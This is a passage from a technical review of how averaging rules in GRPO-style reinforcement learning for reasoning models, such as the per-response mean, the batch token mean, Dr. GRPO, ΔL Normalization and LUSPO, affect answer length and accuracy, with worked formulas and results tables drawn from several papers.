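A single wrong answer cut off at the token limit can reverse the direction of the update. Take 12 answers, 6 right ones of 1,500 tokens and 6 wrong ones of 1,200. Subtracting the tokens in wrong answers from those in right answers gives +1,800, a push toward length. If one of the wrong answers instead reaches a limit of 4,096 tokens, the total drops to about −1,100. Under the per-response mean, the same change weakens the push toward length by about five-sixths but leaves it positive, because each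 token of the cut-off answer has a weight of 1/4,096. So the token limit discourages long answers, and dividing by response length weakens that effect. On this point the analysis supports the complaint in DAPO about overlong failures.

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing overlong answers can keep answers from growing longer. Its experiments, which used about 200,000 GPU hours, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens, but it earned a reward of 1 only if its answer was right and no longer than 4,000 tokens. The average answer fell from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. Another run left answers over 4,000 tokens out of the loss, so they were neither rewarded nor penalized. After about 200 steps, the model began to produce overlong answers, nearly all of them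 wrong.

DAPO removes one pressure to keep answers short by leaving cut-off answers out of the loss, and adds another by penalizing very long answers. How much answers grow in such a system depends on how these changes interact with each other and with the averaging rule.

Wu and colleagues also tried leaving out all wrong answers, so that training only contrasted right answers under 4,000 tokens, which earned 1, with right answers over 4,000, which earned 0. After about 400 steps, the model's answers became very short and it stopped reasoning. This is what we would expect if training amplifies existing links between length and reward, because here the reward depended only on length.

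### Equal credit for every token

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that answers grow longer because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, instead of asking how much each token improved the chance of success. This happens before the loss is divided by length. They call it the root cause and regard length penalties as treating a symptom.

To test the idea, the team compared GRPO with a simpler procedure. The model samples answers, a checker sorts them into right and wrong, and training raises the probability of the right ones and lowers that of the wrong ones, with a fixed weight of 0.5 for both. A second version trains only on the right answers. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Countdown number puzzle, with five answers per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

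Under GRPO, and under the version trained on both right and wrong answers, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, while right answers lengthened only slightly. Under the version trained on right answers alone, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length. Training on wrong answers therefore seems to lengthen them. Another possible explanation is that wrong answers became fewer in all the runs, leaving only the hardest puzzles. The run on right answers alone is evidence against this, because its wrong answers also became fewer but not longer. However, this run reached a lower accuracy (54%, against 71% for GRPO and 66% for the version with both), so it filtered out fewer of the easier puzzles.

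The experiment does not separate the effect of equal credit from the effect of dividing by length, because no run keeps the wrong answers and changes the divisor. Samineni and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, use the divisor to explain why length grows. Without that division, equal credit does not favor long failures. Equal credit is what the standard derivation gives when the checker scores only the whole answer.

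Cliff is a more direct test, because it drops equal credit but keeps the batch token mean. A stronger model marks the first mistake in each wrong answer. Tokens after the mistake get the usual negative advantage, while tokens before it get a value from zero to the full advantage of a right answer, set by a parameter $\lambda$. Cliff then shifts all the advantages by a constant so that they average zero over the group's tokens. If equal credit caused lengthening, this should have made answers shorter, but they became longer.

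| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,279 | 61.7% |
| Cliff, no credit before the mistake ($\lambda = 0$) | 1,506 | 65.7% |
| Cliff, half credit ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 1,481 | 64.7% |
| Cliff, full credit ($\lambda = 1$) | 1,959 | 64.0% |

Han and colleagues' count predicts whether answers grow or shrink. Under plain GRPO, answers lengthen if right ones are longer than wrong ones. Under Cliff with $\lambda = 0$, and with the first mistake halfway through the average wrong answer (roughly where it settled in their runs), answers lengthen if right ones are more than half as long as wrong ones. With full credit and half the answers right, that threshold falls to zero, so answers always lengthen. The model can then earn credit by writing more correct but useless steps before it goes wrong, which fits the extra 450 tokens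 and the lower accuracy in the last row. Answers can lengthen without equal credit, and some alternatives to it lengthen them more.

### Wrong answers under PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* traces lengthening to reinforcement learning in general, in an analysis that begins with PPO. PPO uses its second network to predict the reward at each token, and the surprise at the end, $R$, is the difference between the actual reward and the last prediction. A parameter, also written $\lambda$ but unrelated to Cliff's, controls how far back this surprise reaches. At the common setting of 0.95, the last token gets all of it, the one before gets 95%, the one before that about 90%, and so on. If the predictions barely change from one token to the next, the shares over a long answer add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 times the surprise, however long the answer is. PPO code then takes the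 average over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

For a wrong answer with a surprise of −1, the loss is 0.1 at 200 tokens and 0.01 at 2,000. The paper's conclusion about right and wrong answers under PPO depends on the formula that gives these values.

But length enters this formula only through the average. Without the division by $T$, both wrong answers would have the same loss of 20. The paper describes lengthening as inherent in reinforcement learning, but its PPO result is better read as Liu and colleagues' complaint applied to another algorithm. The paper objects to their version of the argument because a longer answer adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor, so looking at the divisor alone misses details. That objection is sound, but it also applies to the PPO formula, which compares the losses of whole answers, whereas a training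 step changes the probabilities of individual tokens.

The experiment that accompanies the formula has a similar weakness. The team trained the same small R1-imitating model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so the final reward was always −0.5. Answers grew longer as the loss fell. But if the loss is proportional to $1/T$, it will fall whenever answers get longer, whatever the cause.

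Another theorem in the paper compares ending an answer at a given token with continuing for one more. If the answer's advantage is negative, GRPO lowers its loss by making the end token less likely at that point, and if the advantage is positive, by making it more likely. Only the sign of the advantage matters, so the result does not depend on the averaging rule. But the theorem treats all earlier tokens as fixed. In a wrong answer, the update also lowers the probability of those tokens, which makes stopping earlier more likely. Han and colleagues' count includes both effects, and by that count, answers get shorter in a group where the wrong ones are longer.

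### Which questions the model trains on

If answer length results from the mix of successes and failures, changing the training questions should change it even when the loss function stays the same. The choice of questions does affect length, but not always in the same direction.

*Concise Reasoning* trained a model on three sets of four competition problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Under both PPO and GRPO, answers became shorter on all three sets as accuracy rose. The model was then trained with PPO on just eight MATH problems that it could sometimes solve. Its average answer on the MATH500 test shrank from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The paper argues that training on hard problems lengthens answers until the model can solve more of them, after which answers get shorter.

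Under GRPO, this account does not extend to questions that the model always fails, because their rewards produce no update. When the team ran GRPO on four such olympiad problems, only the penalty for straying from the original model remained, and answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. PPO had lengthened answers to the same problems. Any lengthening under GRPO therefore has to come from questions that the model sometimes gets right.

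Wu and colleagues split a large set of mathematics questions at a success rate of one half. Training only on the harder part made answers collapse early, with a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's choices and a drop in test scores. Training on the easier part shortened answers smoothly and lowered scores on difficult tests little or not at all. The *Concise Reasoning* account suggests the opposite for hard questions, and the most likely reason for the difference is the reward. Wu and colleagues counted long right answers as failures, so their failures included many long answers and their successes included none. The count gives the right direction but would not have predicted that hard questions shorten answers more, because its factor $\sigma$ is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as successes become rare. Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the scarcity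 of successes, which left the model to overfit to short outputs, and to the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to rare successes.

### A reward that depends on length

The reward itself can also affect answer length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, then froze its reward-predicting network, called the critic, and used its score as the reward for further training. The critic's scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, but they were lower for longer answers, even among answers to the same question with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43 between score and length over 16,384 answers). When the team used the raw score as the reward, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and the model stopped reasoning.

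Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of this length effect from the score, but length still drifted during training. Whether answers grew or shrank depended on how strongly the team had corrected the score. The model could exploit any remaining preference for long or short answers. With the corrected score as a continuous reward, accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% of ordinary PPO, and later fell as length drifted. The team finally set a threshold that turned the corrected score into a reward of 1 or 0. In three runs of more than 300 steps, the average length then stayed within 13% of where it had started, because changing the length of an answer already above the threshold could not raise its reward.

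Liu and colleagues used a checker that returned 1 or 0, so the model had no sliding score of this kind to exploit. The reward still depended on length at the token limit, where a response that was cut off got a 0 even if it would have reached the right answer a little later.

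## The case that every way of averaging favours something

Liu and colleagues removed the length divisor because the formal derivation has none. Every token then counts the same, so a response with ten times as many tokens has ten times the weight in the update. Several groups regard this as a length bias too and have looked for a rule that favours neither short nor long responses.

### Equal tokens or equal responses

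Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, compare a correct answer of 50 tokens with a wrong one of 500. Under the per-response mean, each token of the short answer has ten times the weight of a token of the long one. If the loss is not divided by length, the long answer's 500 token gradients add up to far more than the short answer's 50. Ding, Zhang and colleagues call this the "length bias dilemma" and see no correct middle ground.

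In July 2026 the same group turned the dilemma into a theorem. It covers training in which each response gets a single reward and the code multiplies the loss of every token by a weight that depends on the response's length. No such weight both keeps the gradient unbiased and gives every response an equal contribution whatever its length. Their family of weights is

$$w(o) = |o|^{\alpha-1}.$$

Each token has weight $|o|^{\alpha-1}$, so a response of $|o|$ tokens has a total weight of $|o|^{\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the per-response mean, where every response has a total weight of 1. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives Dr. GRPO, where every token has a weight of 1, so a response's total weight is its length. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a token in a 200-token response counts 3.2 times as much as one in a 2,000-token response, but the longer response still counts 3.2 times as much in total.

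The earlier four-answer example shows why the two demands conflict. It has two equally likely wrong answers, one of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, each with a reward of 0. Expected reward does not depend on which of them loses probability, so its gradient pushes both down equally. A rule that gives them different multipliers pushes them down unequally, so its average update points in a different direction from the gradient. An unbiased rule must therefore use the same multiplier at every length ($\alpha = 1$), which gives the longer response ten times the total weight.

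"Equal contribution" could also mean an equal effect on the network's weights. The summed gradient of a response grows roughly with the square root of its length, so in this sense responses contribute equally at $\alpha = 0.5$, which is neither of the standard rules. Equal contribution therefore still conflicts with unbiasedness, which requires $\alpha = 1$.

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, notes that the theorem rests on explicit assumptions about which policies the model can realise. If every response had the same length, for example, any weighting would meet both demands. The argument above requires responses with the same reward but different lengths, and a model that can move probability between them.

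### A larger pull need not tilt the average

The word "bias" has two different meanings in this dilemma. The per-response mean makes the average update point away from the gradient of expected reward, whereas equal token weights give long responses more influence on each update but keep the average update correct.

A toy model with a single weight, the log-odds of stopping, shows how both can be true. At each position the model either stops, with probability 0.1, or writes another token, so its answers average 10 tokens. The end token contributes 0.9 to the gradient of the log-probability and every other token contributes −0.1, so an answer of $L$ tokens contributes $1 - 0.1L$. That is 0.9 for a one-token answer, 0 for a 10-token answer and −3 for a 40-token answer.

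If a coin toss decides the reward, length has nothing to do with success, and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. A right answer of 40 tokens changes the log-odds of stopping by −1.5, and a wrong one by +1.5. These changes are large, but they occur equally often and cancel. If longer answers were right more often, the changes would not cancel, and the model would learn to write more, as it should, because that would raise the reward.

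The cancellation holds only on average over many samples. The average size of a pull in this model is about 0.35, so a 40-token answer pulls more than four times as hard as average, in a direction that depends on the coin. About one answer in sixty is that long. In a group of 16, one such answer can account for much of the update.

*S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on training from human preferences, contains a similar calculation. Under mild assumptions, the expected squared size of the gradient grows with sequence length. The paper concludes that this "does not necessarily encourage longer outputs per se" but makes training less stable. In Ding and colleagues' example, the 500-token answer is wrong, so its larger total discourages a long answer more strongly rather than favouring length.

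### Pairs of equal length

Ding and colleagues propose avoiding the choice of an averaging rule by comparing only texts of equal length. Their method, EqLen, generates two responses to a question in parallel. When one ends, the method cuts the other at the same length and compares the two. It then generates two new continuations of the cut response and repeats the process until both have ended. Training uses only the newly generated tokens and skips pairs with equal rewards.

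Both pieces in an EqLen pair have the same length, so dividing by length doesn't change their relative weight. But the loss divides each piece by its length and then averages over the pairs, so a token in a 50-token piece has ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token piece. Across pairs, EqLen still gives more weight to tokens in shorter pieces, as the per-response mean does.

EqLen's way of scoring the unfinished piece could also favour longer answers. The finished response gets its own reward, while the unfinished one gets the highest reward among its continuations. Suppose the finished response and each continuation are equally likely to be right, at 25%. With two independent continuations, the unfinished response earns a reward 44% of the time, because only one of them has to be right. Training would then make the end token less likely at that point, even though stopping and continuing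 are equally good. Averaging over the continuations, which Ding and colleagues also tried, would remove the advantage of continuing.

The reported results for EqLen on Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Next are good, with gains over the strongest competing method of 5.4 percentage points on AIME 2025 and 5.8 on HMMT 2025, another set of competition problems. Unlike ordinary GRPO, EqLen also rewards parts of a response separately, so it is unclear from these gains how much equal length contributes.

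### Balancing right answers against wrong ones

Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to equal token weights because they upset the balance between right and wrong answers. If $k$ of the $G$ answers to a question are right, GRPO's advantages add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ over the right answers and $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ over the wrong ones. The per-response mean keeps this balance. The batch token mean multiplies each group's total by the group's average length, so the group with longer answers gets more weight. Huang and colleagues call this "sign-length coupling".

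In the earlier group of 16 answers, the 4 right ones averaged 1,000 tokens and the 12 wrong ones 1,400. The right answers have 4,000 tokens with an advantage of 1.73 each, which totals about 6,930. The wrong answers have 16,800 tokens at −0.58 each, which totals about −9,700. The wrong answers therefore have 1.4 times the total weight of the right ones, which equals the ratio of their average lengths.

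Their remedy averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers and then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each:

$$J_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\sum_t m_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}}\sum_t m_{i,t}.$$

Here $N_{\text{right}}$ and $N_{\text{wrong}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the right and wrong answers, and $m_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token from the GRPO objective. Since $N_{\text{right}}/k$ is the average length of the right answers, the formula is the per-response mean, except that it divides each answer's total by the average length of its group, right or wrong, instead of by its own length. Two wrong answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens to the same question then have the same weight per token, which addresses Liu and colleagues' complaint, and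 the two groups balance again.

It is less clear that the imbalance was a bias in the first place. With rewards of 1 and 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = \nabla J, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(1-R)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = -\nabla J.$$

The left-hand equation is the policy gradient, and the right-hand one follows because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over all responses. So for a single question, making right answers more likely and making wrong answers less likely move the model's parameters in the same direction on average. Giving wrong answers 1.4 times the weight changes the size of the average step but not its direction. Schwab shows more generally that the direction changes only if the weights vary among the right answers or among the wrong ones. Apart from small effects of using a sample's own lengths as divisors, Balanced Aggregation and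 the batch token mean therefore agree on the direction for each question. They differ in how noisy the update is and in how much each question counts. They can also differ when the code takes several steps on one batch, because after the first step the responses no longer come from the current model and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ no longer averages exactly to zero over them.

Huang and colleagues also plot the training loss. It drifts far above zero under the batch token mean and stays close to zero under the other two rules, which they take as confirmation of the coupling. The plot does show that wrong answers were longer than right ones, but it doesn't show that training is unstable. Before the first step on a batch, the loss under the batch token mean is $-\sum_i A_i|o_i|$ divided by the number of tokens, which is above zero when wrong answers are longer (about +0.13 in the example). Under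 the other two rules, it is exactly zero because the advantages add up to zero.

Their accuracy results are better evidence. The team trained two models with the DAPO method under each of the three rules, changing nothing else. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could give answers of up to 2,048 tokens, and Qwen3-1.7B up to 8,192. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 questions per step and 16 responses to each question. They used two sets of mathematics questions, DAPO-17k and the larger Polaris. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five mathematics tests and one programming test, at the best point in training and at the last step.

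| Model and training questions | Measured at | Per-response mean | Batch token mean | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | Best point | 35.8 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| | Last step | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | Best point | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| | Last step | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | Best point | 34.1 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| | Last step | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
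| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | Best point | 48.1 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| | Last step | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Neither standard rule scores best in every case. Huang and colleagues say that the batch token mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the per-response mean suits Qwen3-1.7B. This mostly holds, but on DAPO-17k Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with a higher score under the per-response mean, and on Polaris Qwen3-1.7B had a slightly higher peak under the batch token mean. Most of the gaps are under two points, and the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs. The clearest result is that Qwen3-1.7B's score fell furthest from its peak under the batch token mean, ending training about five points below its best on both question sets.

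They attribute the pattern to two properties of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers varied more in length, which makes the per-response mean's light weighting of long answers more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B's answers varied less, but its wrong answers were longer than its right ones by a wider margin, which makes the coupling worse. The measured lengths fit this explanation, but with only two models, many other differences between them would fit the pattern too, including the fourfold difference in the token limit.

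### Weights that reduce noise

If long responses make the update noisier, one could accept some length weighting in exchange for less noise. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from this idea. The method appears as *ΔL Normalization* on Microsoft Research's page for the paper.

They first measured the noise. Qwen2.5-7B answered one mathematics question 128 times, and for each answer they computed the summed gradient in part of the network's last layer. The squared distance of each gradient from the average of all 128 grew in proportion to the answer's length. They then looked for the weights $x_i$ that give the least noisy combined gradient while always adding up to the same constant, $1/M$. If noise is proportional to length, the solution is

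$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j},$$

where $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $M$ is the token limit. Statisticians use the same principle to combine measurements of one quantity, giving the least precise measurement the least weight. For two answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens, the noise relative to the size of the average update is about 1.7 times as high under equal token weights as under these. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO in similar terms, as accepting more noise in return for less bias.

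He and colleagues call their rule unbiased, which seems to contradict Ding's group. But the rule is unbiased only under the strong assumption that the gradients of short and long answers have the same average. The overall average is the gradient of expected reward, but the average at one particular length usually isn't. Suppose that in the toy model only answers of more than 20 tokens are right. A 15-token failure then pushes the model toward stopping sooner, and a 40-token success pushes it toward stopping later, so changing their relative weights changes the direction of the summed gradient.

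Within a question, ΔL Normalization gives each answer a weight proportional to $1/L_i$, just as the per-response mean does, so long wrong answers still get the small penalty per token that Liu and colleagues criticized. But ΔL Normalization keeps the total weight for a question constant. Under the per-response mean, that total falls as answers get longer, so the update shrinks as answers grow during training.

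He and colleagues compared the rules on the Countdown number puzzle and on mathematics, with ten responses per question and the same advantage formula for every rule. The table gives the best accuracy during training, in percent.

| Rule | Countdown, 3B model | Countdown, 7B model | Mathematics, 3B model | Mathematics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
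| Batch token mean | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Fixed divisor | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| ΔL Normalization | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

Among the three older rules, the per-response mean did best in three of the four settings, and Liu and colleagues' fixed divisor did worst in three. On the 3B model's Countdown run, ΔL Normalization beat the per-response mean by 3.6 points, almost as much as the widest gap between the older rules (3.7 points, on the 7B model's Countdown run). ΔL Normalization and the per-response mean weight short and long answers to a question in the same ratio, so the gain must come from how much each question or step counts. On mathematics, a milder weight of $1/L^{0.75}$ did better than $1/L$, reaching 51.7% and 59.2%. He and colleagues suggest that long answers in mathematics contain more that is worth learning.

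He and colleagues got their main result by training the 3B model on Countdown with the rule and DAPO combined. Accuracy reached 86.6% at step 375, a level DAPO alone took 1,000 steps to reach, and finished at 91.3%. In the mathematics runs, accuracy rose when answers suddenly got longer, so they did not see longer answers in themselves as a sign that something had gone wrong.

### Letting training choose the weights

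Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *λ-GRPO*, leave the weighting to the training process. They write the objective as a sum over all the tokens in a group, divided by their number, with an extra factor $f(o_i)$ for each response. Setting $f = 1$ gives the batch token mean. Setting $f = \mu/|o_i|$, where $\mu$ is the group's average length, gives the per-response mean. Their own factor comes from the length of each response relative to its group:

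$$h_i = 1 + r\,\frac{|o_i| - \mu}{\sigma_L}, \qquad f(o_i) = G\cdot\frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_j e^{h_j^{\lambda}}}.$$

Here $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the lengths and $r$ is set to 1/9. The exponent $\lambda$ starts at 0, which gives every response a factor of 1, and the code then adjusts it by gradient descent along with the model. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to long responses and a negative one to short responses.

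The method is better understood as a small correction to the batch token mean than as a compromise between the standard rules. With $\lambda = 1$, a response one standard deviation longer than average gets about 1.25 times the factor of a response one standard deviation shorter, whereas the per-response mean could give the tokens of those two responses weights that differ several-fold. Training adjusts $\lambda$ to increase the objective, which near the start raises $\lambda$ when the longer responses in a group tend to be right and lowers it when they tend to be wrong. So $\lambda$ follows the link between length and reward in the samples, whether or not longer answers cause the success.

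On Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the third rule reached an average accuracy of 37.8%, 43.8% and 53.5% over eight mathematics tests, which is 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points above the per-response mean. The two standard rules were at most 0.6 points apart. Answer lengths were also similar. In the 3B runs, they settled at 680 to 700 tokens under the per-response mean and 660 to 690 under the other two rules. These runs lasted only 160 steps with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the runaway growth that Liu and colleagues described.

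### Why the papers disagree about the direction

These papers contain direct contradictions. Liu and colleagues blame the per-response mean for long answers and recommend equal token weights. Verma (2026), in the collection *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, blames the batch token mean and recommends the per-response mean. The collection's introduction, however, credits Dr. GRPO with finding and removing "the length-inflation bias". The abstract of *λ-GRPO* attributes GRPO's length bias to longer responses contributing "disproportionately to gradient updates", but its method section describes GRPO as a rule that "effectively downweights long responses".

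Most of the disagreement over which rule is fair comes from comparing different quantities, and both sides describe the two rules correctly. Someone comparing single tokens will call equal token weights fair and object that the per-response mean gives each token of a long failure too small a penalty. Someone comparing whole responses will call the per-response mean fair, because equal token weights let long responses dominate the update.

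What happens to answer length depends on how a push on tokens changes the probability of a whole response. The four-answer example assumed that one unit of push per token moves every response's log-probability by the same amount, whatever its length. On that assumption equal token weights are neutral and the per-response mean lengthens failures. Now assume instead that each update affects only the response it came from. The change in that response's log-probability is then its token weight times its advantage times the squared size of its gradient. He and colleagues' measurement suggests that the squared size grows in proportion to length, which gives

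$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q) \;\propto\; A\,|o|^{\alpha-1}\cdot|o| \;=\; A\,|o|^{\alpha}.$$

On this assumption, the per-response mean ($\alpha = 0$) is the neutral rule. Equal token weights ($\alpha = 1$) change the log-probability of a 2,000-token response ten times as much as that of a 200-token one, lowering it for failures and raising it for successes. Verma's recommendation makes sense under this assumption, and Liu and colleagues' under the other. A real network falls somewhere between the two, because different responses share much of the computation that determines when to stop. Experiments are needed to show where a given network falls.

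Even on the second picture, equal token weights lengthen right answers but shorten wrong ones. A complaint that a rule produces "longer answers" can therefore be true of its right answers and false of its wrong ones. On the first picture, the per-response mean lengthens wrong answers but not right ones.

The effect also depends on the task. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on finding every object in crowded images, raises the opposite concern from Liu and colleagues, that the per-response mean makes output too short. A good response that lists about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a model that stops early may write a tenth as much. If the short outputs have positive advantages, which the paper describes as more likely at the start of training, each of their tokens gets about ten times the upward push of a token in a long success, and the model learns to list fewer objects.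 If only the long outputs had positive advantages, the per-response mean would instead push down hardest on the tokens of the short outputs and make output longer.

Selecting which responses to train on can also reverse the effect. Han and colleagues calculate that, under the batch token mean, answers get shorter when the wrong answers in a group contain enough tokens to make the sum of $A_i|o_i|$ negative. *QLPO* (2026), a paper on shortening answers, links the same negative sum to longer answers in GFPO, a method that trains only on the shortest responses in each group. If wrong answers dominate the short responses that GFPO keeps, the update lowers the probability of short responses as a whole, and the lost probability goes to the longer ones that GFPO discarded. *QLPO* reports this growth in length in its own GFPO runs.

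## What happens to length and accuracy when only the averaging changes

The two accounts of how updates to individual tokens change a whole answer differ on which averaging rule is neutral, but both predict longer wrong answers and shorter right ones under the per-response mean than under a fixed divisor. Measuring the size of this gap, and whether it lowers accuracy, requires experiments that train the same model on the same questions and change only the averaging rule. Several groups have run experiments close to this, but most recorded only accuracy, not length.

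### Accuracy under GRPO

Changing the divisor in GRPO usually moves accuracy by a point or two, and changing only the random seed can move it as much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* tested four small changes to the standard GRPO update. The variants' accuracy, averaged over two seeds, ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The paper concludes that such choices matter little at this small scale and so early in training, when every variant is still improving.

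In a larger comparison, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the better rule depends on the starting model. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, the base model and an "aligned" model that had already had further training after pretraining, using a clipped PPO loss and no critic. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 128 questions per step, eight answers per question and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The easy training set came from grade-school problems and the simplest level of MATH. The hard one came from DeepMath, a collection of 103,000 problems, with harder problems more likely to be sampled. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems.

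The base model learned faster and reached a higher peak with the batch token mean than with the per-response mean, especially on the hard questions. The aligned model learned faster and finished with higher accuracy with the per-response mean on most of the training sets. The team's explanation, which they did not test, is that an aligned model already reasons in a stable way, so equalising the token weights is unnecessary and may do harm. In their baseline runs, training improved the aligned models by only about 2%, which suggests that the choice of averaging could make little difference for them.

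Huang and colleagues attributed a similar split to the per-response mean doing worse when answers vary a lot in length. The Qwen3-8B runs could have tested this, but the paper reporting them shows only accuracy curves for the two rules, and its published configuration lists a single seed.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, came to the averaging rule indirectly, while studying what a model learns from right answers and from wrong ones. They took small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 and ran GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens. To separate the two effects, they computed each advantage from the full group of answers, then deleted either the right or the wrong answers before the update. On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% before training,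 36.4% after ordinary GRPO, 35.0% after training on wrong answers alone, and 34.0% after training on right answers alone.

The per-response mean could distort this comparison, because it favours short answers when a model trains only on right ones and long answers when it trains only on wrong ones. Mu and colleagues therefore repeated both runs with Dr. GRPO. The last two columns give the points lost when the model's test answers were limited to 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768.

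| Trained on | Averaging | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Lost to limit, AIME | Lost to limit, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Per-response mean | 35.0 | 68.8 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Wrong answers | Dr. GRPO | 33.2 | 68.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Right answers | Per-response mean | 34.0 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Right answers | Dr. GRPO | 33.7 | 68.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

They conclude that their findings hold without the length bias, and the main one does: training on wrong answers alone still comes close to training on right ones alone. On AIME 2024, though, training on wrong answers scored 0.9 points higher than training on right ones under the per-response mean and 0.5 points lower under Dr. GRPO. Neither gap means much, because when the team evaluated one model four times on AIME 2024, averaging 64 passes each time, the four averages differed by up to 0.8 points. That spread doesn't include any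 variation between training runs.

Only the columns on the right give any evidence about length. An answer that is right but needs more than 8,192 tokens counts as wrong under the shorter limit, so the drop in accuracy under that limit shows how many right answers ran long. Under both averaging rules, the drop is larger after training on wrong answers than after training on right ones. Removing the divisor shrinks the difference between the two kinds of training from 1.5 points to 1.2 on AIME 2024 and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC 2023. The divisor therefore seems to explain a small part of the extra length, and something else explains the rest. However, this measure ignores wrong answers, which Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument is mainly about.

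### A model whose answers cannot grow

Part of the batch token mean's advantage may be unrelated to length. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, trained diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The row was fixed at 256 tokens during training, so wrong answers could not grow past that length.

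To keep very unlikely tokens from dominating the loss, the method drops every token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2. About 13% of the tokens remain, and the per-response version divides each response's loss by the number of its tokens that remain. The batch token mean did slightly better than the per-response version and learned faster, with fewer spikes in the loss, even though both runs capped the size of the gradient.

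The paper does not explain the spikes, but they may come from how the per-response mean weights tokens. If one response keeps 5 tokens and another keeps 50, each token in the shorter response gets ten times the weight of each token in the longer one, and a handful of tokens can then distort the whole update. The same thing can happen in an ordinary model when one answer in a group is very short. A more stable run under the batch token mean is therefore weak evidence about length bias.

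### GSPO, where the divisor shortens answers

The largest measured effect on length comes from a different algorithm, and it runs in the opposite direction from Liu, Chen and colleagues' result. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO, or Group Sequence Policy Optimization. GRPO compares the new and old probability of each token and clips each ratio separately. GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole answer,

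$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If $s_i$ moves too far in the direction the advantage favours, the whole answer drops out of the update. GSPO's objective contains no division by length, but the exponent has the same effect. Differentiating $s_i\hat{A}_i$ gives

$$s_i \hat{A}_i \cdot \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}),$$

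so GSPO uses the per-response mean. The team's variant, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by $|o_i|$, which cancels the factor, and leaves the rest of GSPO alone.

They trained three models both ways, with 128 questions per step and eight answers to each question. The two text models trained on DAPO-17k. Qwen2.5-VL, which also reads images, trained on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and tables. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics tests for the first text model, two for the second, and six image tests for Qwen2.5-VL. Lengths are averages over a validation set.

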